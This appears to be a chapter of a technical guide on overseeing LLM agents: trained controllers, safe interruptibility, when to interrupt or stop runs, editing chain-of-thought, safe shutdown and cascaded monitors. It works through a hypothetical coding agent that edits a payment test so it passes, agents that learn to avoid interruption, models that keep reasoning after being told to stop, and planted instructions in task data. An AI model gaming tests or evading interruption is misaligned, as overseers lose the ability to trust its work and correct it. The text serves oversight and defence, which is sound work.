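Developers can also keep the controller as readable code and train the language model to work with it. *Training Language Models to Cooperate with Inference-Time Controllers* (2026) does this with a method called CALM, whose controllers are Python programs that call the model in different roles. One has the model solve a problem, criticize the solution and revise it, up to twice. Another has three debaters and a judge. Training picks one of six programs at random, runs it on a grade-school maths problem and rewards the model if the final answer is correct, with small penalties for badly formatted output.

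The table gives the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model under three of the programs, depending on which programs it trained with:

| Training | Solve directly | Solve, criticize, revise | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.8% | 49.7% | 36.7% |
| Solve directly only | 75.7% | 57.7% | 74.2% |
| Solve, criticize, revise only | 26.1% | 58.2% | 35.0% |
| Debate only | 40.9% | 59.0% | 71.9% |
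| All six programs mixed | 76.5% | 66.1% | 77.5% |

The 16.8% is suspiciously low, since Meta reported nearly 78% for the same model on these problems. The untrained model probably often failed to produce the required format, so training may have partly taught it the format.

Still, the results suggest that the code is harder to replace than it looks. If a provider has trained a model to solve problems directly, adding a criticism step for safety could reduce accuracy, as it did here, from 75.7% to 57.7%. Mixed training reduced this loss but didn't remove it. On programs with roles absent from the training programs, the mixed model averaged 75.7%, barely above the 74.9% of the model trained only to solve directly. A team that expects to add oversight steps later would do well to include some during training.

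The code shows why the program called the critic, but the critic's verdict, which can end the loop, comes from learned weights. The critic and the solver are also the same model, and training rewards both for the same final result. If that result were "the payment test passes", training would reward both roles if the critic let an edited test through. Such a critic shouldn't be counted as an independent monitor.

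### A model that learns when to plan and delegate

In the most integrated arrangement, developers train the reasoning model itself to make the control decisions. In *Learning When to Plan* (2025), Paglieri and colleagues found that planning before every action wastes computation and makes agents worse at long tasks, but that never planning also limits performance. They first trained a model on examples that mix planning and acting, then used reinforcement learning in Crafter, a survival game in which the player gathers materials and makes tools. At each step, the model receives the current situation and the history, then either writes a new plan before acting or acts without one. The trained agents learned from less experience and reached more complex goals.

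When the model writes a plan, the scaffold can log it. When it doesn't, the log contains only the action and no record of the decision not to plan. People could still steer the trained agents by writing plans for them, and the agents then did better than they did alone. The place where a plan normally appears is therefore a promising intervention point, because the model has learned to act on whatever is written there. The shop could insert "repair the rounding function and leave the test unchanged", but the game results don't establish that an agent would follow a plan that makes its reward harder to get.

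Developers can train delegation in a similar way. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2.5, an open model from January 2026, as an orchestrator that divides a job and creates its own subagents. A job can involve up to 100 subagents and 1,500 tool calls. Moonshot kept the subagents' weights fixed and trained only the orchestrator. Because orchestrators tended to revert to doing everything in sequence, Moonshot rewarded parallel work for its own sake early in training and later shifted the reward towards completing the task. The company claims that this makes jobs up to 4.5 times faster than with a single agent.

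Each delegation is a structured request, so a gate can check, limit or block it. The request doesn't include the orchestrator's reasons for dividing the job that way, and after such training the orchestrator may delegate partly because it was trained to. Wen and colleagues object more generally that training a reasoner to regulate itself entangles problem solving with control. They use a separate controller, which can at least be moved to another reasoner or removed.

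The four arrangements compare as follows:

| What learns | What engineers can log | What they can overrule | Does a logged decision explain itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second model | Every input, choice and inserted phrase | Each choice, or the whole controller | No, though a label can describe the step |
| Heads on activations | The scores and the resulting choice | The thresholds, their order and each choice | The rule does, the scores don't |
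| The model, under a coded controller | The sequence of roles and each output | The program, at some cost in accuracy | The sequence does, a critic's verdict doesn't |
| The reasoning model itself | Plans, tool calls and delegations | Proposed calls, and plans if the scaffold can insert them | No, and some decisions leave no entry |

A controller can learn through updates to its written instructions rather than its weights. *Beyond Meta-Reasoning* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among a reasoner, a monitor that audits its solution, and a controller that accepts the solution, patches it or orders a restart. After each batch of problems, the system summarizes what worked and what failed, and puts the lessons into the instructions for all three roles. With GPT-4o-mini, now an old model, the system scored 85.1% on MATH-500, compared with 72.7% for ordinary chain-of-thought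 prompting, and used about 2.6 times as many tokens.

An engineer can compare yesterday's instructions with today's and delete a bad lesson. But the system chooses its lessons without access to the right answers, and it treats any solution the controller accepts at the first attempt as a success. If the controller accepted an edited payment test, the next batch's instructions could recommend editing tests. The shop could at least read that recommendation before the agent used it.

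### Do two dimensions cover everything?

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) claim in *AutoCRAT* that any control within a single reasoning trajectory comes down to how the model draws its next token and whether it continues. If that were true in practice, an overseer would have only those two things to watch.

AutoCRAT is a small network that chooses a temperature, which controls how random the next tokens are, and a limit on the number of reasoning tokens. It makes these choices at natural boundaries such as the ends of sentences, using inputs from the text generation rather than the model's activations. Luo and colleagues trained it on 19,620 recorded runs of one small model and tested it on four models. Compared with the recommended settings, it used 13.8% to 52.7% fewer tokens and raised average accuracy by 1.6 to 2.1 points.

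The argument for two dimensions is that a model either stops or produces another token at each step, so an intervention that changes neither the chance of stopping nor the next-token probabilities can't change what the model writes. This is correct but gives an overseer very little information, because one of the two dimensions is an entire probability distribution over the model's vocabulary. Forcing the reasoner to write "Wait, let me verify" changes that distribution, and Luo and colleagues put direct edits to the model's activations in the same category. Since models normally stop by producing a special end token, one could even count stopping as part of the distribution and claim a single dimension.

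Temperature covers only a small part of the first dimension. If a token has probability p at temperature 1, its probability at temperature T is proportional to p^(1/T). Suppose the coding agent is about to choose between two tokens, one that leads to repairing the code and one that leads to editing the test:

| Temperature | Repair the code | Edit the test |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 80% | 20% |
| 0.7 | 88% | 12% |
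| 0.3 | 99% | 1% |

Lowering the temperature makes the likelier option even more likely, but no temperature can change which option is likelier. If the agent had been more likely to edit the test, a lower temperature would have made the edit almost certain. An inserted phrase or plan can reverse the preference, which gives an overseer control that AutoCRAT's two settings don't.

The claim also applies only if the model can't explore several lines of reasoning in parallel, revise earlier text, or receive information from tools or outside verifiers. A coding agent does nearly all of these things. Reading a test result or a developer's answer gives it new information, which sampling tokens differently from the same history does not. The two dimensions therefore don't replace a list of decisions to call tools, delegate or ask a person.

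Luo and colleagues acknowledge that fluent but wrong reasoning can show little uncertainty and lead AutoCRAT to cut the budget too early. The log would contain an ordinary budget cut, with no sign that anything had gone wrong.

### How interruptions change what is learned

All these controllers learn from the results of past runs. If people interrupt some of those runs, the results change, and a controller may learn to avoid whatever tends to get it interrupted. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) analyses this problem using the example of a robot that can sort boxes indoors or do more valuable work carrying boxes in from outside. When it rains, a person shuts the robot down and brings it inside. This reduces the robot's reward from outdoor work, so it may learn to stay indoors even on dry days.

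They treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's policy π, the rule by which it chooses actions. After a history h, the probability of action a becomes

θ · I(h) · π_INT(a | h) + (1 − θ · I(h)) · π(a | h)

Here π_INT is the policy the interrupter imposes on the agent, I(h) is how strongly the situation calls for an interruption, and θ is the chance that a called-for interruption takes effect. Roughly, an agent is safely interruptible if its own policy still approaches the policy that would be best without interruptions, even as θ rises towards 1.

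Whether an agent meets this definition depends on how it learns. Q-learning and Sarsa are two classic methods that estimate Q(s, a), the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After each action, which brings a reward r and a new state s′, they move the estimate towards different targets:

- **Q-learning:** r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), using the best available next action.
- **Sarsa:** r + γ · Q(s′, a′), using the next action that actually happened.

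The factor γ discounts later rewards and is 1 in this example. Suppose a finished repair of the payment code is worth 10 points and a crude workaround 6. The developer never interrupts the workaround but interrupts half of the repairs, which then earn 0. For Q-learning, starting a repair is worth 10, because the best next action is to finish it. For Sarsa, it is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so the Sarsa agent learns to prefer the workaround.

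Q-learning is therefore safely interruptible, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Standard Sarsa isn't, because the interrupter's actions affect its value estimates. Orseau and Armstrong fix this by basing the estimates on the action the agent's own policy would have chosen, which brings the value of starting a repair back to 10.

Neither method is what developers normally use for language models. ACTS and MetaCtrl, for example, learn by making several attempts at the same problem. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the average reward, and training makes all the controller's decisions in an attempt more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Here are eight attempts at the shop's task, with the same rewards as before:

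| Approach | Rewards | Average reward | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proper repair, two of four interrupted | 10, 10, 0, 0 | 5 | −0.5 |
| Workaround, none interrupted | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6 | +0.5 |

Training would push the controller towards the workaround, as Sarsa does. If the developers removed the two interrupted attempts first, the average reward would be 7.33. The remaining repairs would have an advantage of +2.67 and the workarounds −1.33, so training would favour the repair. However, this creates another problem when people interrupt because of misconduct. The developers would remove the attempts in which someone caught the agent editing a test, but keep those in which nobody noticed, with full reward.

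Other assumptions don't hold for LLM agents either. The guarantee for Q-learning requires the agent to return to each state repeatedly, while a coding agent may never encounter exactly the same state twice. A language model also generalizes between similar situations, so what it learns from one interruption can change its behaviour in cases where nobody would have interrupted it. And in Orseau and Armstrong's setting, the interruption overrides the agent's behaviour but isn't part of what the agent observes. A coding agent usually receives a message that its call was refused, and can change its approach within the same run without any training.

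Safe interruptibility also doesn't make an agent stop when someone tells it to, since the theory assumes that the interrupter can take control. The shop still needs a mechanism outside the model for taking control.

### Three checks on a trained controller

The simplest check is to replace the controller with a fixed rule and see what changes. Xia and colleagues tried several such replacements on AIME 2024, using the version of ACTS trained only by imitation and a budget of about 10,000 tokens. The complete controller scored 56.7%. The score fell to 49.3% when the controller used the most common phrase for each strategy instead of writing its own, and to 41.3% with random strategies, which also made the reasoner use far more tokens. The choice of strategy therefore seems to matter, but with 30 problems and five runs of each, the drop from using common phrases amounts to only about two problems.

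Luo and colleagues compared AutoCRAT with the best fixed combination of temperature and token limit for each of three benchmarks. AutoCRAT averaged 78.1%, compared with 76.9% for the fixed settings, and used 43% fewer tokens. A team that cares more about predictability than token use could reasonably prefer the fixed settings.

The shop could run 100 old tasks twice, once with its trained controller and once with a short rule that asks before the agent edits tests, stops it after three failures and otherwise lets it continue. If the rule does as well, the shop should use it. If the trained controller does better, the engineers can focus on the runs where the two chose differently, since those show what the controller has learned beyond the rule.

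A replay test gives the controller the same saved state with one signal changed. Xia and colleagues replaced ACTS's remaining-budget percentage with a random number at every step, and accuracy levelled off at 34.7%. It levelled off at 53.9% when they removed the percentage altogether. In both cases, token use no longer followed the requested budget, which is good evidence that the controller uses this signal.

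The shop could do the same with a state in which the agent is about to edit the payment test. Because these controllers choose partly at random, each version needs many replays. The results might look like this:

| Change to the saved state | Controller asks the developer |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| Remaining budget cut from 80% to 10% | 40% |
| Test file renamed, contents unchanged | 35% |
| Different customer name in the test data | 90% |

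This controller has learned to ask less when the budget is low, and it identifies test files mainly by their names. Neither fact would be obvious from the log of a single decision. The engineers should change signals that should affect its decisions as well as signals that shouldn't. They should also change some signals together, because two signals can have a combined effect that neither has alone.

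The last check compares decisions before and after retraining. A new version may solve more tasks and still have stopped consulting people in cases where the old one did. The shop can give 1,000 saved states to both versions:

| | New version asks | New version continues |
|---|---|---|
| Old version asked | 60 | 60 |
| Old version continued | 10 | 870 |

The two versions agree in 93% of the 1,000 states, but the new version continues in half of the 120 states where the old one asked. Some of this could be chance, so the engineers should also run the old version twice and count the states where its decisions differ. If there are 20, chance can't explain most of the 70 changes between versions.

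Saved states come from runs that the old controller steered, so a new controller may lead the agent into situations that the old one never reached. Luo and colleagues recognize a similar weakness in AutoCRAT, which learned from runs with fixed settings but has to act in runs shaped by its own choices. The shop should therefore also have both versions complete whole tasks in a test environment.

If the shop has saved the old controller's weights, it can keep using that controller until the retrained one passes these checks. It can also keep the rule about test files in ordinary code, outside the trained controller. Retraining could then change how the agent debugs, but the developer would still hear about every edit to the payment test.

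## Deciding when to interrupt and what to do next

Once a monitor raises a flag, the scaffold or a person has to choose a response. If the scaffold only records the flag, a false alarm costs almost nothing, but ending the run could throw away an hour of good work. These are the main options, roughly from mildest to most drastic:

| Response | What happens | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Record the flag | The run continues, and someone may read the flag later | Any harm goes ahead |
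| Warn the agent | The scaffold adds a message to the model's input | The warning may distract an agent that was doing well |
| Insert or edit reasoning | The scaffold writes text into the CoT, and the model continues from there | The CoT is no longer purely the model's own |
| Block one call | A gate refuses the call, and the model chooses again | The agent may lose a step it needed, or try another route |
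| Pause for a person | The run waits for a decision | The agent sits idle, and someone has to stop other work |
| Return to an earlier state | The scaffold restores files and history saved before the flagged step | Later work disappears, and effects outside the saved files remain |
| End the run | The scaffold makes no more model calls for the job | The task stays unfinished, and some actions may be half complete |

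*AgentTether* (2026) describes a scaffold that picks the least disruptive response available. It usually adds guidance to a tool result before the agent receives it. If the agent has written text that would end the run too early, the scaffold inserts a message that looks like it came from the user and hands control back to the agent. Its thresholds depend on risk, so it responds to a destructive action on less evidence than it would require for a search for information.

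Mild responses may also do little good. *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026) tested three ways of giving coding agents written advice during a run. None consistently raised the share of bugs fixed, although some reduced token use.

Pausing to ask a person takes attention that may already be scarce. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) reports that the models it studied asked for clarification on 82% to 93% of requests that were already clear. One agent, told to send the draft addressed to Sam, asked which draft the user meant even though there was only one. A developer who answers such questions all day is likely to give less thought to an important one.

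### When intervening raises task success

An intervention can rescue a run that would have failed, but it can also derail one that would have succeeded. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, derive a rule for when the rescues outnumber the derailments. Let p be the share of runs that would fail if left alone, r the chance that an intervention rescues a failing run, and d the chance that it derails a good one. The change in the success rate is

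p · r − (1 − p) · d

This is positive when p · r + p · d is greater than d, which gives

p > d / (r + d)

If r is 0.3 and d is 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%. Interrupting runs at random would then make things worse unless the agent fails more often than that. A monitor helps by flagging runs that are more likely to fail than average, so the shop can apply the rule to those runs alone.

Suppose 30% of the coding agent's runs fail, and the monitor has 80% recall and a 20% false positive rate. In 1,000 runs:

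| | Runs | Flagged | Effect of intervening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would fail | 300 | 240 | 72 rescued |
| Would succeed | 700 | 140 | 70 derailed |

Of the 380 flags, 240 (63%) are correct, which is barely above the threshold. The shop interrupts 380 runs and gains two successes. Halving the false positive rate would raise the gain to 37, as would a gentler response that derails half as many good runs.

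This calculation assumes that r and d are the same for every flagged run and that the monitor has no effect on runs it doesn't flag. Vasudev and colleagues instead measure r and d by running the same tasks with the monitor on and off, including the runs it never interrupts. Measured this way, r is 72/300 = 24%, d is 70/700 = 10% and the threshold is 29.4%, just below the overall failure rate of 30%. Both methods give the same answer, but a team that compared the overall failure rate with the 62.5% threshold would wrongly expect a loss.

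For their experiments, Vasudev and colleagues trained a small monitor to predict failure at each step. On new tasks of the kind it was trained on, it had an AUROC of 0.94. When it put the chance of failure above 60%, the scaffold either undid the last action and let the agent try again, or carried out the action and added a warning. It could do this up to three times per run. They tried each response with and without a correction for the monitor's overconfidence. The table gives the success rate without the monitor and with the best of these four versions:

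| Tasks | Agent's model | No monitor | Best version |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA (questions that combine several facts) | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% |
| GAIA (research with web and other tools) | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 14.5% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 31.1% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 16.7% |
| ALFWorld (a simulated household) | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 8.6% |
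| | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.8% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 16.6% |

The comparison slightly favours intervention because it takes the best of four attempts, yet success rose only on ALFWorld, where the agents nearly always fail. The monitor was accurate, so poor predictions don't explain the losses elsewhere. On HotPotQA, interrupting Qwen at random, about as often as the monitor did, gave a 49% success rate, compared with 51% when the monitor chose when to interrupt. Qwen also stayed below its original 57% at all six monitor thresholds tried between 0.4 and 0.9.

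Interruptions hurt MiniMax most because each one tended to trigger more. A warning would make it abandon a correct answer and start searching, the monitor would flag the search, and the agent would run out of steps. The share of HotPotQA questions it never answered rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

The rule is arithmetic, so it always holds for the runs used to measure p, r and d, but its ability to predict later results from a small pilot needs testing. Vasudev and colleagues ran a pilot of 50 ALFWorld tasks with Qwen, which gave a failure rate of 89%, r of 12% and d of 56%. The threshold was therefore 82%, and the pilot correctly predicted that intervention would help on the full set of 202 tasks. But Qwen completed only about five of the 50 pilot tasks without the monitor, so the 56% is a very rough estimate.

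Some apparent rescues and derailments are also due to chance. For Qwen on HotPotQA, always keeping the better of two ordinary runs would have raised success from 57% to 68%, so about 11 tasks in 100 must fail on one run and succeed on the other without any intervention. In one set of 100 tasks, the monitor appeared to derail 11 and rescue 7, which is close to what two ordinary runs would produce. A pilot should run the agent twice without the monitor to measure this variation. Chance can't explain MiniMax's 26-point drop, though.

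One of the paper's tables lists 58 rescues and 13 derailments for GLM-4.7 across HotPotQA and GAIA. That would be a clear improvement, but GLM-4.7's success rate didn't rise on either benchmark. The success rates are probably the safer evidence.

A perfect monitor, one that interrupted only the HotPotQA runs that were going to fail, would have raised success by only 4 to 8 percentage points. Choosing the better of two complete runs would have added 7 to 11 points, assuming someone could always tell which was better. The shop could do something similar by having the agent repair the bug twice, in separate copies of the project, and keeping the repair that passes more hidden tests. That uses twice the computation and wouldn't work for live payments, since both runs would charge the card.

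Interrupting is more worthwhile when better help is available. *Calibration Is Not Control* (2026) tested interventions by an expert in ALFWorld, with two small models as agents. At points spread over the run, intervening was the best choice 78% of the time, quitting 13% and continuing 9%. In all eight runs of the experiment, a score that predicted whether intervening would succeed led to better choices than one that predicted whether the agent would fail. Even a run that is nearly certain to fail may not be worth interrupting if no useful help is available.

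### Waiting for the agent to correct itself

Agents often notice their own mistakes. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors that agents made while using websites and desktop programs. The agents recovered from 725 of them without help, typically within two or three steps. In one case, an agent typed an airport code into the browser's address bar, noticed the mistake on the next step and later reopened the airline's site.

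The recovery rate varied with the model. On the same desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 45.6% of its errors and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 65.9%. Interventions that used to help may therefore become unnecessary after a team upgrades its agent.

Duan and colleagues also tried to predict, when an agent made an error, whether it would fail to fix it. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, their method found 64% of the errors that went unfixed, and 72% of its warnings were right. They didn't intervene, so nobody knows whether acting on the warnings would have improved the results. An agent that can't fix an error alone may not be able to fix it after a warning either.

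Vasudev and colleagues found another reason to wait. On HotPotQA, every run that an intervention derailed had received it in the first two steps, when the agent often already had the right answer. But waiting isn't always better. On ALFWorld, Qwen succeeded on 7.9% of tasks when the scaffold could undo actions at any point, and on 4.3% when it could undo them only late in the run.

Instead of reacting to a single bad step, a monitor can accumulate evidence over many. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn then Bet*, do this with readable rules, such as one that fires when the agent repeats an earlier action and its latest tool call fails. The monitor starts with a score of 1 and, after every step, multiplies it by

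e^(λX) / (1 − p₀ + p₀ · e^λ)

Here X is 1 if the rule fires and 0 if it doesn't, p₀ is how often the rule may fire in a run that needs no help, and λ sets how strongly the score reacts. With p₀ = 0.2 and e^λ = 4, the monitor multiplies the score by 2.5 when the rule fires and by 0.625 when it doesn't.

If the rule fires on a fifth of the steps by chance, the expected multiplier is 0.2 × 2.5 + 0.8 × 0.625 = 1, so the expected score doesn't grow. The chance that the score ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. If the coding agent starts by running the same failing command five times in a row, the rule fires on the last four attempts and the score reaches 24, so a monitor with a threshold of 20 would stop the agent. If the agent runs the command only twice and then takes three ordinary steps, the rule fires once and the score ends at 0.38.

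Chen and colleagues used the method to stop a small coding agent early on runs that were likely to fail. This saved 34% of the tokens but stopped 13.6% of the runs that would have succeeded. The reported percentages are consistent with the monitor stopping 29 failing runs and 3 of the 22 successful ones, out of 120 runs in total. On those counts, about 91% of the stops were correct, but stopping runs at random would have been correct 82% of the time because the agent failed that often. For an agent that usually succeeds, the same rules could easily stop too many good runs to justify the savings.

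### Stopping a run to prevent harm

Some harmful runs succeed at their task. If the coding agent charges a real card to check its repair, the payment test may pass, and a monitor that predicts task failure would have no basis for flagging the run. To decide when to stop a run for harm, the shop has to compare the damage a stop prevents with what it loses by stopping needlessly.

Suppose 1% of runs are harmful, and the monitor has 90% recall and a 2% false positive rate. In 10,000 runs:

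| | Runs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 90 |
| Harmless | 9,900 | 198 |

Only 90 of the 288 flags (31%) are right. Let H be the harm that a justified stop avoids and C the cost of a needless one. Ending every flagged run pays when 90 × H is greater than 198 × C, or

H > 2.2 × C

Stopping the agent can be the right policy even though most of the monitor's flags are false alarms. If a needless stop wastes 20 minutes of the developer's time, stopping is better whenever the harm avoided is equivalent to more than 44 minutes of work. An unauthorised charge to a customer would easily exceed that threshold, but a stray temporary file wouldn't.

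The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The stop comes before the harm and prevents all of it. If it prevents only half, the total harm has to exceed 4.4 times the cost of a needless stop.
- The monitor is as accurate in real use as it was in testing, and harmful runs are as common. If only one run in 10,000 is harmful, the ratio rises from 2.2 to about 222.
- Ending a harmful run costs nothing in itself. An abrupt stop halfway through a change to the shop's database could do damage of its own.
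- All harmful runs do about the same damage, and the shop can measure damage and delay on one scale. It may reasonably refuse to do this for a leak of customers' data.

Pausing may take less time than ending the run. If a review takes five minutes, reviewing all 288 flagged runs takes 1,440 minutes, while the 198 needless stops would waste 3,960. Pausing is clearly better if the reviewer never makes mistakes. But if the reviewer approves half of the harmful runs, which would still be much better than the paid testers did with dangerous commands, ending the runs would prevent 45 more harmful outcomes and take 2,520 more minutes. Ending them would then be better if preventing each harmful outcome were worth more than 56 minutes.

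The shop could reasonably use different rules for different flags. For a repair that seems to be going badly, it can let the agent continue for a few steps, since version control can undo any edits. For a payment, it should stop the call first and investigate afterwards, because the agent's ability to correct itself doesn't help once the money has left.

### What happens when someone edits the reasoning

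The scaffold can steer a model by writing directly into its CoT. In a simple version tested in *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025), software scans the text for a trigger, such as the start of the reasoning or the word "wait", and adds a sentence there. The model then continues as though it had written the sentence itself. For the payment test, the sentence might be "I should repair the code and leave the test unchanged."

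One experiment used SEP, a test in which the data for a task contains an unrelated instruction that the model should ignore. The inserted sentence told the model to follow only the instructions in the task itself. For R1-Qwen-32B, an open model from early 2025, the share of unrelated instructions it ignored was as follows:

| | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 34.8% | 50.2% |
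| Prompt with a similar reminder | 46.2% | 66.4% |

The model did its main task about as well as before. But even in the best case it followed a third of the unrelated instructions, so the sentence can't replace a gate.

In another test, several R1 models refused fewer than 20% of harmful requests. Adding a sentence about being a respectful and honest assistant raised that rate by more than 40 percentage points, and the larger models still answered almost as many harmless requests as before. A longer, more detailed safety instruction increased refusals of harmful requests further, but it also made the model refuse more harmless ones.

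Nearly all of these results come from text inserted at the beginning of the reasoning, before a monitor would have had anything to flag. Insertions in the middle or near the end had less effect, possibly because a model is harder to redirect once it has followed one line of thought for some time. The paper is therefore better evidence for giving a model standing instructions than for correcting it partway through its reasoning.

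This is compatible with the harm that Vasudev and colleagues found from early interventions. Their warnings suggested that the agent's latest action was probably wrong, which could make it give up a correct answer. An instruction to leave the tests alone doesn't imply that the agent has made a mistake.

Editing can break reasoning that was working. *Answer Engineering* (2026) applied local edits to make models follow set decision procedures, including one for a medical diagnosis. It reports cases in which the unedited run was correct and the edit introduced an error. Most providers of closed models don't let customers write into the CoT, so the shop would need to run an open model. The scaffold should record which words the model didn't write, as with the phrases that a trained controller inserts.

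### Interrupting a model partway through its reasoning

In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) tested how models respond to being interrupted while thinking. They let open models solve maths and programming problems, recorded the full reasoning, then cut it off at points between 10% and 90% of its length. At each cut, they either ended the reasoning and required an answer, asked the model to hurry, or gave it new information that changed the problem.

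**Requiring an answer.** Models were generally more accurate the later their reasoning was cut off. When cut off early on a hard problem, they often kept reasoning inside the answer, which could grow to ten times its usual length. In programming tasks, they continued in the code comments. Telling a model to stop thinking therefore doesn't reliably work, and an overseer who needs it to stop has to halt its output from outside.

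Asking a model to hurry did little damage on easy problems. On hard ones, some models stopped reasoning almost immediately and gave a wrong answer, and accuracy fell by up to 30%. A scaffold that tells an agent it is running out of time could cause the same problem.

**Giving the model new information.** Accuracy fell by up to 60% when the update came late. Models often treated the correction as possibly fake and kept working on the original problem, even though the system prompt had told them to expect updates. Wu and colleagues added a short note in the model's own voice, saying that the user had sent the update and that the model had verified this. The note fixed the problem on the two easier maths sets but only partly on harder maths and programming.

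The note works by making the model less suspicious, which is useful only if the update is real. Only the scaffold should therefore be able to write such a note, and only after checking where the update came from. Otherwise the model could trust planted text in the same way.

These were single questions without tools. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, interrupted agents as they worked on 165 tasks on copies of real kinds of website, such as a shop and a map service. The agent began with a request that was incomplete, partly wrong or too detailed. At 60% of the length of an uninterrupted run, the user added, corrected or withdrew something. The table shows how many of the 165 tasks each model completed when the user added a requirement:

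| Model | Without the update | With the update | Succeeded without it but failed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 22 | 91 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22 | 73 | 4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 63 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 19 | 49 | 5 |
| Qwen3 | 14 | 44 | 2 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 14 | 36 | 5 |

The gains are large because the updates contained information the agent needed and the runs without them were usually bound to fail, so they don't show that interruption itself helps. The last column is a better indication of the risk of interrupting. Across the six models, 20 of the 105 runs that would have succeeded without the update failed after it, or 19%. For Opus it was 1 in 22, so stronger agents may cope better, though these numbers are small and some of the failures could be chance.

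Most of the agents that adapted did so within about ten actions. The update hardly changed the number of actions, but it increased average output by 138 tokens for Opus and 1,699 for Haiku. The biggest increases mostly came from runs that failed anyway. If an agent is still struggling ten actions after a correction, more time probably won't help, and the scaffold could pass the case to a person.

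### Stopping safely and resuming

Blocking a model's output leaves a lot behind. Scripts may still be running, subagents may be working, and any credentials the agent used will still be valid. Suppose the monitor flags the shop's agent while it is changing the database, has a payment request in progress and has delegated work on a shared library to a subagent. The scaffold could stop it in this order:

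1. **Refuse new actions.** The gate rejects every new tool call from the agent and its subagents. This only works if the scaffold has kept a list of all the subagents, including any that other subagents started.
2. **Revoke credentials.** The scaffold cancels any temporary access it gave the agent. If the agent has read the live payment key, someone has to replace the key at the payment provider, because copies may exist in the trajectory or in a script.
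3. **Stop subagents and background processes.** This includes scripts, scheduled jobs and programs on other machines. If one of them is in the middle of a change, the scaffold may have to let that change finish first.
4. **Finish or undo half-completed actions.** The aim is to leave the database and files in a consistent state.
5. **Save the state.** The scaffold keeps the full trajectory, the subagents' trajectories, the changed files and a list of what it stopped, finished or undid.

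The order can depend on the reason for the stop. If the agent is misusing a credential, revoking that credential comes first. If the agent is only stuck, cutting off its database access halfway through a change could do more harm than letting the change finish. Cleanup may also need access that the agent no longer has, so the scaffold should have its own credentials for it. Ordinary code or a person should do the cleanup, because what the monitor detected is a reason not to trust the agent.

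Whether to finish or undo an action depends on the kind of action. Databases can usually cancel a group of uncommitted changes, and version control can restore a file. Payments are harder to handle because the scaffold may send a request and get no reply. It then can't determine whether the customer has paid, and resending the request could charge the card twice, so it has to check with the provider. Many payment services let the caller attach a unique identifier to each request so that they can detect repeats, but the scaffold has to attach it before first sending the request.

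Returning to a saved state has similar limits. Restoring files doesn't recall an email or make a leaked key secret again. How much of the history the scaffold restores also matters. If it removes all trace of the flagged action, the agent may repeat it, but if it keeps everything, any planted text that caused the problem may still be in the model's input.

When the agent resumes, it needs to know what changed while it was stopped. In one of Zou and colleagues' cases, an agent was comparing walking and driving times on a map when the user changed the starting point. In the failed run, the agent could acknowledge the message and still leave the old starting point in the form, so its answer used the wrong route. In the successful run, the agent edited the form and recalculated the route before answering.

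For the payment job, the message to the resumed agent might say that the developer stopped the run, the database change has been undone, the old key no longer works, and the agent must use the provider's test account. It should also list any files the developer has edited and any subagents that no longer exist. It needn't describe exactly what triggered the monitor. AgentTether's warnings, for example, name the kind of action that caused concern but not the exact values the check expected.

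Continuing usually saves work. Wu and colleagues found that models often needed fewer tokens to take in an update than to start over, especially on programming problems, so continuing makes sense after an ordinary change of plan. After a suspected prompt injection, it is safer to start a new agent with the original request, the files someone has checked, and a short summary of the work already done.

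In either case, the scaffold can allow only reads and test runs at first. Once the agent has reread the payment code, checked the state of the database and rerun the original test, the scaffold can let it edit files again.

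## Combining monitors and testing their coverage

A company whose agents take millions of turns can't afford to run its most thorough monitor on every turn, so it usually chains several monitors, with the cheapest first.

### Why the cheap monitor runs first

Suppose the shop grows until its agents take a million turns a year, of which 1,000 are harmful. An activation probe costs almost nothing, a model reviewer costs 1 cent per turn, and an investigating agent, which reads the history and checks files, costs $1 per turn. The probe reads every turn, and each later monitor reads only what the previous one flagged. Each monitor catches 90% of the harmful turns it receives. Of the harmless turns they receive, the probe flags 5%, the reviewer 2% and the investigator 10%.

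| | Harmful turns | Harmless turns |
|---|---|---|
| All turns | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Flagged by the probe | 900 | 49,950 |
| Then flagged by the reviewer | 810 | 999 |
| Then flagged by the investigator | 729 | 100 |

Running the investigator on every turn would cost $1 million. In the chain, the reviewer reads 50,850 turns for about $510, and the investigator reads only 1,809 turns for $1,809. People get 829 alerts a year, about 16 a week, and 88% of them are correct.

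However, the misses add up. The recall of the whole chain is the product of the recalls of its parts:

R = r₁ × r₂ × r₃ = 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9%

The probe misses 100 harmful turns, the reviewer 90 and the investigator 81, so 271 never reach a person. A later monitor can't recover what an earlier one discarded, so even with a perfect reviewer and investigator, this chain would catch only 90% of harmful turns.

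Designers therefore usually set the first monitor to flag too much. If the shop lowers the probe's threshold to flag 98% of harmful turns and 20% of harmless ones, the chain catches 794 harmful turns instead of 729. Catching the extra 65 costs about $4,600 a year and gives people 300 more false alarms.

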